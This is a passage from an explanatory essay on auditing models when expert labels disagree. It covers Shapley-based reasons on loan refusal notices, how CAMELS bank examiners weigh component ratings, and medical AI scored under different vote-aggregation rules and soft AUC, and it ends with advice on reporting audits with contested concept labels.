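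Ranking factors by single corrections can also mislead. If the model instead added 4 when at least one factor was adverse, correcting only one of two adverse factors would change nothing, so neither would appear to matter. Baseline Shapley would still give each of them 2.

The two tests for lists also disagree about this application. Here "without" a factor means resetting it to the reference value.

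| Reasons on the notice | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Delinquency and utilisation | 7 | 6.5 |

The second notice does better on comprehensiveness, because resetting utilisation also removes its joint effect with credit history, but the first does better on sufficiency, because utilisation has no effect unless the history is short.

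The names of the factors matter too. The Wells Fargo method groups related inputs into factors that a lender can explain to applicants. If the lender grouped credit history and utilisation as "limited and heavily used credit", the group's Shapley share would be 4, making it the first reason on the notice. Merging the two would therefore reveal a warning sign, unlike merging the pigment networks, which hid one from an auditor.

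An auditor with access to the model could verify all these numbers. She could report that correcting utilisation alone would have reversed the refusal, and that the notice didn't mention utilisation. She could not conclude that the lender had misreported its calculation, since the two stated factors do have the largest Shapley shares. She also could not infer from the notice that the model ignores utilisation. Whether the lender left out a "principal reason" depends on what makes a reason principal, and the commentary allows more than one answer. To prevent a lender from choosing whichever method gives the least awkward reason, she could require it to fix the method, the groups and the reference profile before seeing the results.

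Asking more loan officers would not settle this dispute, because it concerns how to divide up a known score. Whether a business is weak is a separate question, which no method of dividing up the score can answer. The auditor can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by first changing the explanation method while keeping the application, the model and the factor names fixed, and then keeping the method fixed while several officers supply the labels. If the model uses an officer's rating of the business as an input, both kinds of disagreement can affect the same notice. The officer's bonus may influence the rating, and the reference profile may determine whether "weak business" appears among the reasons.

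## Bank examiners: the same component ratings, different verdicts

Bank examiners in the United States rate each bank on six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The initials give the rating system its name, CAMELS. The examiner in charge then gives the bank an overall rating, called the composite. All the ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A composite of 1 or 2 means the bank is healthy, while a 3 or worse brings much stricter supervision. The composite also affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches.

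Like a concept bottleneck model, CAMELS goes from concepts to a verdict, but people do both steps. Examiners can choose how to combine the six component ratings. They can also let the composite reflect something they did not record under any component, which a strict bottleneck would prevent.

### Estimating disagreement from rotation

*Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) analysed 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. Each examination had only one lead examiner, so the researchers could not compare two people's ratings of the same bank at the same time. They relied on rotation instead. State and federal agencies take turns examining these banks, and each agency rotates its examiners among the banks in a region. Over time, examiners in the same state should therefore see banks of about the same average quality. If one examiner keeps giving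 worse ratings than the others, the difference probably comes from the examiner rather than the banks.

The researchers first predicted each composite from the state, the date and figures that the bank had filed, such as its capital, profits and overdue loans. They then calculated

d = actual rating − predicted rating.

A positive d means that the examiner was tougher than expected from the figures. In a single examination, the cause could be either her habits or something she learned on site. Averaging d over all her examinations gives a better measure of her habits, because all examiners should get banks with hidden problems about equally often. The data supported this assumption. Examiners who were tough on other banks did not get banks with worse figures, or banks whose existing loans were about to deteriorate.

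Examiners' average toughness had a standard deviation of 0.135 rating points, after a correction for the small number of examinations per person. The standard deviation of all ratings was 0.66, so differences in average toughness account for only about 4% of the variance in ratings, close to the 2.4% for physicians' leniency in HealthBench.

Small differences still matter, because ratings are whole numbers and the serious consequences start at 3. In simulations, a bank that would otherwise get a 2 had a 4.2% chance per examination of getting a 3 or worse because of who examined it, and a 5.0% chance of getting a 1. A rough calculation gives similar figures. If the underlying scores of such banks were spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5, shifts with a standard deviation of 0.135 would push about 5% over each boundary. In the actual data, 7.9% of banks with a 2 got a 3 or worse at their next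 examination, so differences between examiners could explain about half of these downgrades.

Some banks do get two ratings at once, when state and federal examiners visit together and report separately. Agarwal and colleagues left these visits out of their main sample but used them in a later version of the paper. *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise* (2025) reports that the two agencies' ratings differed in 28% of these cases, and their management ratings in 31%. If these banks had the same mix of ratings as the main sample, agreement by chance would be about 44% and Fleiss' kappa about 0.5, well above the rough limit of 0.2 for the loan officers' decisions. Part of the disagreement arises because federal examiners are on average 0.07 points tougher than state examiners.

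An examiner's toughness also changes what the bank does next. To measure this, Agarwal and colleagues used only the part of each rating that they could predict from the examiner's toughness on other banks. When this toughness made the composite rating one point worse, the bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets rose by 1.79 percentage points within a year, and its loan growth fell by 9.7 percentage points. The effects lasted two to three years, although the later estimates are less precise. The estimates also include the effects of anything else that tough examiners do, such as the advice they give managers.

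Examiners usually differ by much less than a full point. The same estimates imply that an examiner one standard deviation tougher than average leads to about 0.24 points more capital and 1.3 points less loan growth, averaged over all banks. In states where ratings had been hard to predict, banks also held more capital and lent less before receiving any bad rating, presumably as a precaution.

### Half the weight on management

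To find out how examiners combine the components, Agarwal and colleagues modelled the composite R as a weighted sum,

R = w_C C + w_A A + w_M M + w_E E + w_L L + w_S S,

where each letter is a component rating and the weights add up to 1. They estimated the weights that best reproduced the examiners' composites. They also estimated the weights that best predicted the bank's composite at its next examination.

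| Component | Weight in examiners' composites | Weight that best predicts the next composite |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 12% | 12% |
| Assets | 15% | 20% |
| Management | 49% | 29% |
| Earnings | 11% | 13% |
| Liquidity and sensitivity together | about 13% | 26% |

The management rating counted for nearly half of the composite, and for 56% in the years after the financial crisis. It was also among the components hardest to predict from a bank's figures, which suggests that it depends heavily on the examiner's judgement. Any disagreement about management therefore has a large effect on the verdict.

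Agarwal and colleagues suggest that examiners, like other people, rely too much on impressions from meeting someone in person. There are simpler explanations. The rules told examiners to give management "special consideration" in the composite, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The factors for the management rating also included the bank's overall performance and risk profile, so it partly repeats the other five ratings. And an examiner who has already decided on a composite rating of 3 may mark management down to justify it. Any of these would raise the estimated weight on management even if examiners did not overrate their impressions.

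The weights also varied with how tough the ratings were. In the toughest quarter of the sample, management had 37% more weight than in the most lenient quarter, and earnings had 22% less. Even capital, which examiners can judge largely from ratios, had 29% less weight where ratings were furthest from the prediction, in either direction, than where they were closest to it.

These are comparisons between groups. Lead examiners averaged six examinations each, too few to reliably estimate six separate weights per person. The regression also assumes that the weights do not depend on the component ratings. If examiners pay more attention to whichever component looks worst, the regression's estimates are not average weights.

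### Two examiners who agree on every component

Suppose two examiners both give a bank a 3 for management and a 2 for every other component. They weigh the components differently, and their gap over how much management should count is about as large as the gap between the toughest and most lenient ratings.

| Component | Both examiners' rating | First examiner's weight | Second examiner's weight |
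|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2 | 15% | 12% |
| Assets | 2 | 17% | 14% |
| Management | 3 | 41% | 56% |
| Earnings | 2 | 13% | 10% |
| Liquidity | 2 | 7% | 4% |
| Sensitivity | 2 | 7% | 4% |
| Weighted sum | – | 2.41 | 2.56 |
| Composite | – | 2 | 3 |

Two examiners give a bank identical component ratings, but one calls it healthy and the other puts it under stricter supervision. More training in recognising weak management would not resolve the disagreement, because they already agree that the management is weak.

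Silicon Valley Bank had these component ratings before it collapsed in 2023, and its composite rating was 3. With the average weight of 49% on management, the sum would have been 2.49, which rounds to 2.

None of this research involved an AI model, but a concept audit can miss the same kind of difference. Suppose developers train a separate bottleneck model on each examiner's ratings, and both models predict all six components perfectly. The models still give this bank different verdicts because they differ in f, the part that turns concepts into an answer. An audit of concept accuracy would give both models a perfect score because it doesn't check how they weigh the concepts.

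An auditor can test how f weighs the components by setting all six to 2, changing management to 3 and seeing whether the composite changes. If f is a weighted sum, she can also read the weights directly. In either case, she needs examples in which the components conflict. A bank with a 2 on every component gets a composite of 2 whatever the weights are, so she can't learn anything about the weights from a test set full of such banks.

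The auditor also needs something to compare the model's weights with. The seven-point melanoma checklist fixes the points for each criterion, but CAMELS has no fixed weights, so she would have to ask several examiners. She could give them the same component ratings and ask each for a composite, which would show how much they disagree about weights alone. She could then have them rate the components from the bank's documents to see how much disagreement that adds.

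### What examiners know that a formula misses

Agarwal and colleagues found that examiners' departures from the predicted rating contained useful information, which would be lost if a formula replaced their discretion. When an examiner gave a tougher rating than predicted from the bank's figures, the bank's share of overdue loans tended to rise in the following quarter, and its next composite rating tended to be worse. The tough rating probably didn't cause either change, because the bank had made most of those loans before the examination, and tough ratings tend to make banks more cautious, which improves their next composite.

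The examiners' composites also predicted trouble better than a simple formula based only on the filed figures. In *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), the revised version of the paper, more complex machine-learning models outperformed the examiners' ratings at narrow forecasting tasks. But the models could not reproduce the ratings themselves, which cover more than the next quarter's overdue loans.

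The researchers then tried a compromise that kept the examiners' component ratings but combined them using the fixed weights in the right-hand column of the weights table. This reduced the weight on management from 49% to 29%. The reweighted composite predicted problems with existing loans slightly better than the examiners' own composite did. It predicted the next composite less well, even though the researchers had chosen the weights for that purpose. The next examiner may have been influenced by the earlier composite, or the original examiner may have used information not in any component. Rounding to whole numbers may also have made the reweighted version less accurate.

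Moderate limits on discretion therefore look promising, but the evidence for them is modest. Agarwal and colleagues also report that the examiners who departed most from the predicted ratings were no better than the others at forecasting trouble, and conclude that their extra discretion only adds noise. Repullo thinks they should state this conclusion less strongly, because the differences behind it are only marginally significant. He also argues that information gathered on site is a noisy signal of a bank's health, so researchers cannot cleanly separate the information in a rating from the noise.

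A fixed formula with a 29% weight on management would have given Silicon Valley Bank a weighted sum of 2.29 and a composite rating of 2, so the warning would have disappeared. One bank cannot show which weights are best overall, because a heavy weight on management will also have produced false alarms at other banks.

An auditor who makes experts settle on one verdict could lose information in the same way. If one examiner gives a bank a 3 because of something she noticed on site, a majority vote or a fixed formula may replace it with a 2. A model trained on the resulting labels could not learn from what she noticed. Disagreement can also itself be a warning sign, as it was with the loan files. Researchers could test this for banks by using the joint visits to check whether banks with split ratings later did worse than banks on which both agencies agreed.

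### New rules for the management rating

The agencies' analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 also suggested that management had the most influence on the composite. In May 2026, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which sets common standards for the agencies, proposed to end the "special consideration" given to management. The proposal in the Federal Register would also remove several factors from the management rating, including how well managers respond to auditors and supervisors. Weak risk management would generally justify a rating of 3 or worse only if it resulted in "material financial risk".

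For the example bank, this could turn a disagreement about weights into one about a threshold. If the examiners think the bank's weak management creates a material financial risk, the proposed definitions point to a 3 for both management and the composite. If they don't, both ratings should usually be 2. The verdict then depends on what counts as material. Campbell (2026) reports in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected that the term was ambiguous. The proposal still lets examiners give some components more weight than others, depending on the bank.

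Rossi (2026) argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that less scrutiny of management would make supervisors miss clear signs of future problems. The agencies acknowledge that the change could make ratings less informative, but consider this unlikely.

FFIEC (2026) announced the final revisions on December 4 and recommended that its member agencies adopt them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has not yet adopted them. Its examiners will use the existing system until it does, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

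A model trained on past ratings will have learned both the old definition of weak management and its old weight in the composite rating. If an agency changes both, the model's composites could stop matching the examiners' even though the banks have not changed. An auditor could find out why by comparing the model's ratings with the examiners', separately for management and for the composite. If the management ratings still match but the composites don't, the model is probably using the old weight.

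## Medical AI scored under different readings of the same labels

If an agency redefines "weak management", a model's ratings can become less accurate even though its outputs stay the same. Medical researchers can produce this effect without a new definition by keeping the experts' votes and the model's outputs fixed and changing only how they turn the votes into a reference standard. Comparing the resulting scores shows how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the treatment of disagreement.

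### Three, four or five votes out of five

*Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping* (Cif, Demailly and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for detecting eight kinds of involuntary movement in videos of patients. These include chorea (irregular, dance-like movements), athetosis (slow writhing) and myoclonus (brief jerks). Software tracks the patient's joints, and the model estimates how likely each kind of movement is in each stretch of about ten seconds. The researchers trained it on 25 adults and tested it on 12 children with genetic movement disorders. Five specialists independently recorded which of the eight movements each child had.

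Fleiss' kappa was 0.64 overall, but it was about 0.8 for chorea and myoclonus and only 0.21 for athetosis, which one specialist saw in two children and another in eight. Cif and colleagues therefore scored the model under several aggregation rules. They counted a label as present if it had at least three votes, at least four, or all five, and absent otherwise. Under these rules, 29%, 23% and 19% of labels were present. The team also tried leaving out labels that had some votes for "present" but too few to meet the rule, so that "absent" meant no votes at all.

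They compared two versions of the model. The original used the same cut-off for every movement. For the adjusted version, they used the labels of five of the children to choose a separate cut-off for each movement, without retraining the model. The scores below are based on the 56 labels of the other seven children. Overlap is the number of movements present in both the model's output and the reference standard, divided by the number present in either.

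| What counts as present | Labels scored | Original: accuracy / overlap | Adjusted: accuracy / overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 votes | 56 | 80.4% / 0.548 | 83.9% / 0.633 |
| At least 4 votes | 56 | 82.1% / 0.536 | 85.7% / 0.655 |
| All 5 votes | 56 | 87.5% / 0.655 | 80.4% / 0.512 |
| At least 3 votes, in-between labels left out | 43 | 73.5% / 0.548 | 85.6% / 0.714 |
| At least 4 votes, in-between labels left out | 40 | 76.2% / 0.560 | 90.0% / 0.786 |
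| All 5 votes, in-between labels left out | 37 | 82.9% / 0.679 | 89.3% / 0.762 |

The adjusted version does better under five of the six rules and worse under the third. The published counts of correct and incorrect answers explain the difference by showing how each version handled labels with different numbers of votes.

| Votes for "present" | Labels | "Present" in the original's output | "Present" in the adjusted output |
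|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 or 2 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

The adjusted version found three movements that four of the five specialists had seen and the original had missed. If "present" requires all five votes, these three count as false alarms, and the original is scored as correct for missing them. Unanimity is a strict standard only for "present", since a single doubter is enough to make a movement "absent". An auditor might overlook this and choose unanimity because it sounds like the most careful rule.

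Leaving out the in-between labels introduces its own bias. The three-vote version of that rule keeps a 3–2 vote for "present" but drops a 4–1 vote for "absent". The original version had answered "absent" for all 13 dropped labels, matching the majority, so it lost 13 correct answers. The adjusted version lost ten correct answers and three false alarms, and its lead in accuracy grew from 3.5 points to about 12. Cif and colleagues conclude that the benefit of adjustment is most robust on labels with clearer agreement, but part of that benefit comes from the rule's stricter standard for "absent".

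The test also covered only seven children, and the specialists had picked the other five, whose labels set the cut-offs. When the researchers tried all 792 ways of choosing five children, the median overlap on the remaining seven was 0.51. The original version's overlap across all 12 children was 0.507, so with a typical choice of children the adjustment may not have helped.

The choice of raters can matter as much as the number of votes. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) tested software that looks for prolonged seizures in recordings of brain activity. Its authors include staff of Ceribell, which makes the software. Five experts read all 604 recordings. The researchers formed every possible panel of three and counted a prolonged seizure as present if at least two members saw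 one. The number of recordings with a prolonged seizure ranged from 4 to 18, depending on the panel. The software's median sensitivity (the share of these recordings it detected) was 71%, compared with 50% for experts outside the panel, but it also raised more false alarms than they did.

Alsherbini and colleagues then kept only the 582 recordings on which at least 80% of the experts agreed. The software's sensitivity rose to 100%, but only two of the remaining recordings showed a prolonged seizure.

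### Scoring against shares of votes

A vote threshold gives the same label to a 3–2 decision and a unanimous one. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the share of "present" votes as a soft label and scoring the model against that. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, does this for yes/no answers. If three of five raters marked a post as hateful, a "yes" from the model counts as 0.6 of a true positive and 0.4 of a false positive.

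On the children's videos, the same method gives the adjusted version between 2.0 and 3.2 more correct decisions out of 56 than the original, depending on whether the three extra movements in the second row of the vote table had one vote or two. So on these seven children, the adjusted version agreed more often with a randomly chosen specialist, even though it scored lower under the unanimity rule.

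Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, apply soft labels to the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Sort the cases by the model's score, highest first, and let p be the share of raters who voted "present" for a case. Then

soft AUC = Σ pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) / [Σp × Σ(1 − p)],

where the sum in the numerator covers every pair in which case j ranks above case i. Each term is the chance that a random vote on the higher case is "present" and a random vote on the lower case is "absent". If all the raters agree on every case, this is the ordinary AUC.

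Suppose five raters judge four cases. A gets five votes, B three, C two and D none, so the soft labels are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. They add up to 2, as do the shares of "absent" votes, which makes the denominator 4. For a model that ranks the cases A, C, B, D, the numerator is

- 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 for C, which ranks below A,
- (1 + 0.4) × 0.4 = 0.56 for B, which ranks below A and C,
- (1 + 0.4 + 0.6) × 1 = 2 for D, which ranks below all the others.

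The soft AUC is 3.16/4, or 0.79. For the ordinary AUC, a majority vote makes A and B positive and C and D negative.

| Order of the cases | Ordinary AUC | Soft AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (ideal) | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| B, A, C, D | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The two imperfect models change places. Swapping two neighbouring cases changes the numerator by the difference between their soft labels. Putting B above A costs 0.4, because B is disputed and A is not, but the ordinary AUC ignores this because both are positive. Putting C above B costs only 0.2, because the raters were nearly evenly split on both. Even the ideal order scores less than 1, so soft scores shouldn't be compared with ordinary ones. (The paper also writes the formula in a way that pairs each case with itself. Here that would add 0.12 to every score and leave the order of the models unchanged.)

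Whether the ordinary or the soft ranking is better depends on what the votes mean. If B is a blurred photograph, a model that is more confident about B than about A should probably lose points. But the share of votes doesn't measure how serious a finding is. If B is a faint early cancer and A is an obvious, harmless growth of the same general type, a doctor may well want B at the top of the list.

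Lionetti and colleagues tested four older image networks on 13 tasks. Three tasks came from ENHANCE, a skin dataset in which students rated the asymmetry, border and colour of lesions. The other ten were findings in two chest X-ray datasets, VinDr (three labels per image) and CheXpert (eight). By their published scores, switching to the soft AUC changed which network scored best on four of the 13 tasks. The same switch for average precision, which puts more weight on the top of the ranking, changed the best network on five.

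Some of these changes are tiny. For lesion colour, the new winner's soft AUC was 0.560 and the old winner's was 0.558. The change was larger for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in VinDr, where EfficientNet beat VGG-16 on the ordinary AUC, 0.958 to 0.928, but lost to it on the soft AUC, 0.903 to 0.924. The paper's text also lists pulmonary fibrosis in VinDr among the tasks with a new winner, but its table shows VGG-16 leading on both measures.

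They also rescored ten models from a public CheXpert competition on five findings. Soft scoring changed which model had the highest AUC on two of them. For an enlarged heart, the winning model fell to sixth place, but only 0.004 separated the top six soft scores. The results therefore mostly show that rankings of nearly equal models are fragile. Soft scoring made rankings somewhat more stable when the researchers repeatedly resampled the raters' votes. Rankings by soft average precision were significantly more stable than ordinary ones on eight of nine tasks, but rankings by soft AUC were significantly more stable on only three.

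### Comparing a model with experts

Developers often report that a model performs as well as specialists. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that such claims mean little if the specialists disagreed about the reference standard. Suppose five radiologists split 3–2 on an X-ray and the majority answer becomes the label. A sixth radiologist from the same group has about a 60% chance of matching it, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the label was unanimous, the sixth radiologist should match it nearly always, while a coin toss would still match it half the time. A test full of 3–2 cases therefore can't easily distinguish an expert from a coin toss. Over 100 such cases, an expert has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more.

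The researchers checked this on 500 CheXpert X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the reference standard, and three others were the human comparison. They split the results by how the five had voted. The table shows two findings for Gemini 3, one of four models they tested. "Support devices" are objects such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding | Vote | X-rays | Gemini 3: accuracy / F1 | Radiologists: accuracy / F1 |
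|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3–2 | 50 | 62% / 0.75 | 67% / 0.72 |
| | 4–1 | 105 | 77% / 0.86 | 90% / 0.93 |
| | 5–0 | 345 | 72% / 0.76 | 98% / 0.98 |
| | All | 500 | 72% / 0.78 | 93% / 0.93 |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 63% / 0.67 | 66% / 0.64 |
| | 4–1 | 196 | 72% / 0.69 | 79% / 0.71 |
| | 5–0 | 162 | 91% / 0.35 | 98% / 0.70 |
| | All | 500 | 75% / 0.66 | 81% / 0.68 |

The results for support devices match the prediction. Gemini 3 scores nearly as high as the radiologists on the most disputed X-rays but 26 points lower than them on the unanimous ones. A test with only the 50 disputed X-rays would therefore have suggested that it performs at about an expert level.

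Elangovan and colleagues also highlight the enlarged hearts, where the model trails by only 0.02 in F1 overall but by 0.35 on the unanimous cases. This example is weaker. Only 3.7% of the unanimous X-rays, or six, show an enlarged heart, and F1 is very sensitive to a few errors when positives are that rare. Their own formula makes this clear. If a share m of the cases is positive and a rater matches the majority with probability p, the expected F1 is about

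2mp / (2mp + 1 − p).

With p = 0.97, this gives 0.97 if half the cases are positive but only 0.71 if 3.7% are. The model's accuracy trails by 7 points on both the unanimous and the 4–1 cases, so the gap is no wider on the clear cases.

Disagreement also makes models harder to compare. Gemini 3 was better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5, on the unanimous cases but seemed slightly worse on those split 3–2.

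*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three inexpensive models with individual dermatologists, using the other two members of a three-person panel as the reference. The best model's first diagnosis matched the pair's top choice 29.1% of the time, and the third dermatologist's did so 28.6% of the time. The model and the dermatologists were about equal on this test, but the dermatologists mostly failed to match each other. On an easier test, whether any listed diagnosis appeared on either colleague's list, the dermatologists scored 74.4% and the model 68.4%. The 78 cases were also harder than average, because the researchers could only use cases for which they could reconstruct who had given which diagnosis.

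*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024) reports that a skin model trailed dermatologists by 5 percentage points on photographs taken in clinics. The gap was wider on the photographs with a unanimous panel diagnosis, where the model scored 82% and the dermatologists scored over 90%. Disagreement can also inflate a model's absolute score. Elangovan and colleagues cite *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that ignoring uncertainty makes estimates of performance in dermatology too optimistic.

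Elangovan and colleagues doubt that soft labels solve the problem, since either answer matches half the experts when they are evenly split. That is true of an individual case, but evenly split cases have little influence on which model has the higher soft AUC, as the example with B and C showed, so the clear cases can still separate a good model from a bad one. A single soft score doesn't show where the errors are. To find them, an auditor would need the score at each level of agreement, along with the number of cases and the share of positives at each level, so that readers can spot a result based on only six X-rays.

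### Images that both models and dermatologists get wrong

In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five image networks to sort dermoscopic images into eight diagnoses. All five misclassified the same 823 images. If the errors had been random, the networks would have shared about three at most. The researchers then showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, 190 of these images and 80 control images that all the networks had classified correctly.

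| | Difficult images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the comparison | 152 | 74 |
| Majority diagnosis matched the recorded one | 45 (29.6%) | 49 (66.2%) |
| Cohen's kappa, majority diagnosis against recorded one | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Fleiss' kappa among the dermatologists | 0.275 | 0.456 |

The kappa of 0.08 measures the dermatologists' agreement with the recorded labels, not with each other. The contrast with 0.61 exaggerates how unusual the difficult images are, because the controls were images that were easy for every network. A random sample of images would have been a better baseline.

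One explanation is that the recorded labels are wrong, since choosing images on which every model contradicts the label is a good way to find labelling errors. Cino and colleagues consider this unlikely because they could trace the source of the label for 254 of the difficult images, and a pathologist had confirmed 245 of those diagnoses under the microscope. But in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 suspicious lesions from German hospitals and all agreed on 53.5% of them. The panel's diagnosis differed from the local pathologist's in 14.9%. Some of the 245 confirmed labels could therefore be wrong, and the source of the labels for the difficult images outside the 254 is unknown.

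The dermatologists also disagreed more with each other, which wrong labels alone would not explain. If the images were clear and only the labels were wrong, the dermatologists should have agreed on a different diagnosis about as often as they agreed on the controls.

Another explanation is that the images don't contain enough information. The abstract calls image quality a primary driver of the failures, which seems too strong, because the dermatologists flagged only 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise poor. Even if all 18 were difficult images, they would make up less than a tenth of the difficult group, and the researchers appear to have left them out of the comparison anyway. But a sharp image can still lack the necessary information if the diagnosis depends on how the lesion feels or on cells visible only under a microscope.

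It is also possible that the images are informative but misleading, so that people and networks make the same mistake. For 18 of the 58 difficult melanomas, most of the dermatologists who gave a diagnosis called the lesion an ordinary mole. None of the 14 basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, was recognised by a majority. If the diagnoses made under the microscope were correct, these are real errors.

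The study doesn't show how many images fit each explanation, but comparing the networks' wrong answers with the dermatologists' would help. If nearly all of them gave the same alternative diagnosis, the label would be wrong or the image misleading, and several pathologists could re-read the biopsy to find out which. If their answers varied widely, the image would probably contain too little information.

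If a developer had used the dermatologists' majority as the reference standard instead of the recorded diagnosis, the 18 melanomas would have the label "mole", and a model that called them moles would be marked correct on all 18.

### Whether disagreement excuses a bad model

One objection is that these scoring methods make a bad model easier to defend. Soft labels give it partial credit on disputed cases, and restricting the test to clear cases excludes its failures on the disputed ones. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) raises a related concern, that soft metrics measure whether a model's outputs match the spread of human opinion, not whether its decisions are good.

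The objection is strongest where the disputed cases are also the dangerous ones. The eight German pathologists agreed unanimously on only ten of the 73 melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper tissue, which are cancers that doctors most want to catch early. A test limited to unanimous cases would drop the other 63, a larger share than the 54% of melanomas that the cleaned version of Derm7pt lost. Yet researchers do exclude disputed cases. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, for example, compares each reader with two others and leaves out every case on which those two disagree.

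But disagreement can't excuse errors on cases where the experts agreed. In the children's videos, experts agreed well on myoclonus (kappa 0.81), but both versions of the model missed it in all four children who had it. Cif and colleagues suggest that the software tracks joints too coarsely to pick up brief jerks. For support devices, Gemini 3 was wrong on 28% of the unanimous X-rays. Scoring each level of agreement separately exposes both failures, which a single average could hide.

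An auditor can report the model's answers on disputed cases next to the experts' votes without calling either wrong. She might find that a model almost always answers "absent" when experts split 3–2, which a doctor would want to know. If disputed cases are more common in one group of patients, such as people with dark skin, she should also report how many of that group's cases are disputed. Otherwise a model could fail that group mostly on cases that carry little weight in the score.

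All of this requires several graders per case. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers AI for eye images, found that only 25% of 167 test datasets had labels from three or more graders, and 17% had a single grader. About a third had no reported number of graders.

### What a biopsy or a later outcome can settle

A biopsy can settle a dispute about a diagnosis if pathologists can read it reliably. *Dermatopathology of Malignant Melanoma in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2017 study in which 187 American pathologists interpreted skin biopsies. They matched an expert consensus about 92% of the time for slightly abnormal moles and 72% of the time for invasive melanomas. For severely abnormal moles and the earliest melanomas, they matched it less than half the time. Biopsies are least reliable for many of the lesions that are also hard to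 judge from a photograph.

Some researchers test how much their results depend on the pathologist. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* is the plan for a study of prostate biopsies in which one lead pathologist regrades samples from several hospitals. If the AI agrees poorly with a hospital's own grades but well with the lead pathologist's, the problem is probably the hospital's grading standard and not its scanner or laboratory.

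Outcomes can also be missing or altered. Surgeons usually remove only suspicious-looking lesions, so most harmless-looking moles never get a biopsy to show whether they are cancerous. Alsherbini and colleagues say that a definitive diagnosis of prolonged seizures would require the patient's history and later recordings. But if a doctor treats the patient at once, the later recordings may look normal whether or not the first one showed a seizure.

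A biopsy or outcome helps much less with concept labels, because it usually doesn't measure the concept. All 12 children had a confirmed genetic diagnosis, but the specialists could not use it to decide whether a particular child's movements counted as athetosis. A repaid loan doesn't prove that the business was strong, and a patient's recovery doesn't show whether a chatbot's answer in HealthBench expressed enough uncertainty.

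Suppose three of five dermatologists see a blue-white veil on a mole and a model classifies the mole as benign, but several pathologists agree that it is a melanoma. The model has missed a cancer regardless of how the dermatologists voted on the veil. But whether the auditor counts it among the missed melanomas *with a veil* depends on how many votes she requires to record a veil as present.

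## How to report an audit when the concept labels are contested

Suppose an auditor asks two dermatologists to label irregular streaks in 100 images, 16 of which a model has misclassified. Each finds streaks in 30 images, but not exactly the same 30.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors on images with streaks | 9 of 30 (30%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Model errors on images without streaks | 7 of 70 (10%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
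| Gap | 20 points | 6 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | 2 to 38 points | −11 to 22 points |

If the auditor had hired only rater A, she would have reported that the model's error rate is 20 percentage points higher on images with streaks. Her readers could not have known that the gap would have been about 6 points with another qualified rater's labels.

A fuller report would first state that the model got 16 of 100 images wrong, a result that doesn't depend on the raters. It would then say that the model did worse on images with streaks by either rater's labels, with a gap of 6 points for one rater and 20 for the other. A third rater's labels could easily give a gap outside that range, which is not a confidence interval.

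The confidence intervals in the table show only how much each gap might change with another sample of 100 images. They are wide, and B's includes zero. With 400 images and the same error rates, they would narrow to 11 to 29 points for A and −3 to 14 for B. The 14-point difference between the raters would remain, because they would still define a streak differently.

### Publishing labels, vote counts and agreement

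The totals don't show where the raters disagreed. Suppose the full labels look like this:

| Who found streaks | Images | Model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters | 22 | 5 |
| Only A | 8 | 4 |
| Only B | 8 | 1 |
| Neither | 62 | 6 |

The raters agree on 84 images. Their findings differ only because of the other 16, where the model made four errors on A's images and one on B's. The auditor can look at those five errors. If A's four are all images with very faint streaks, "the model has trouble with faint streaks" may describe the problem better than either gap.

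She can also repeat the audit under several aggregation rules.

| Streaks count as present if | Errors with streaks | Errors without streaks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters found them | 5 of 22 (23%) | 11 of 78 (14%) | 9 points |
| Either rater found them | 10 of 38 (26%) | 6 of 62 (10%) | 17 points |
| Each rater's vote counts as half | 7.5 of 30 (25%) | 8.5 of 70 (12%) | 13 points |

The gap is above zero under all three rules, but there are other ways to settle the disputes. If a third expert decided each of the 16 images separately, the gap could range from −1 to 29 points. The auditor should therefore choose her main rule before she sees the model's errors, and also report the gap under the other rules.

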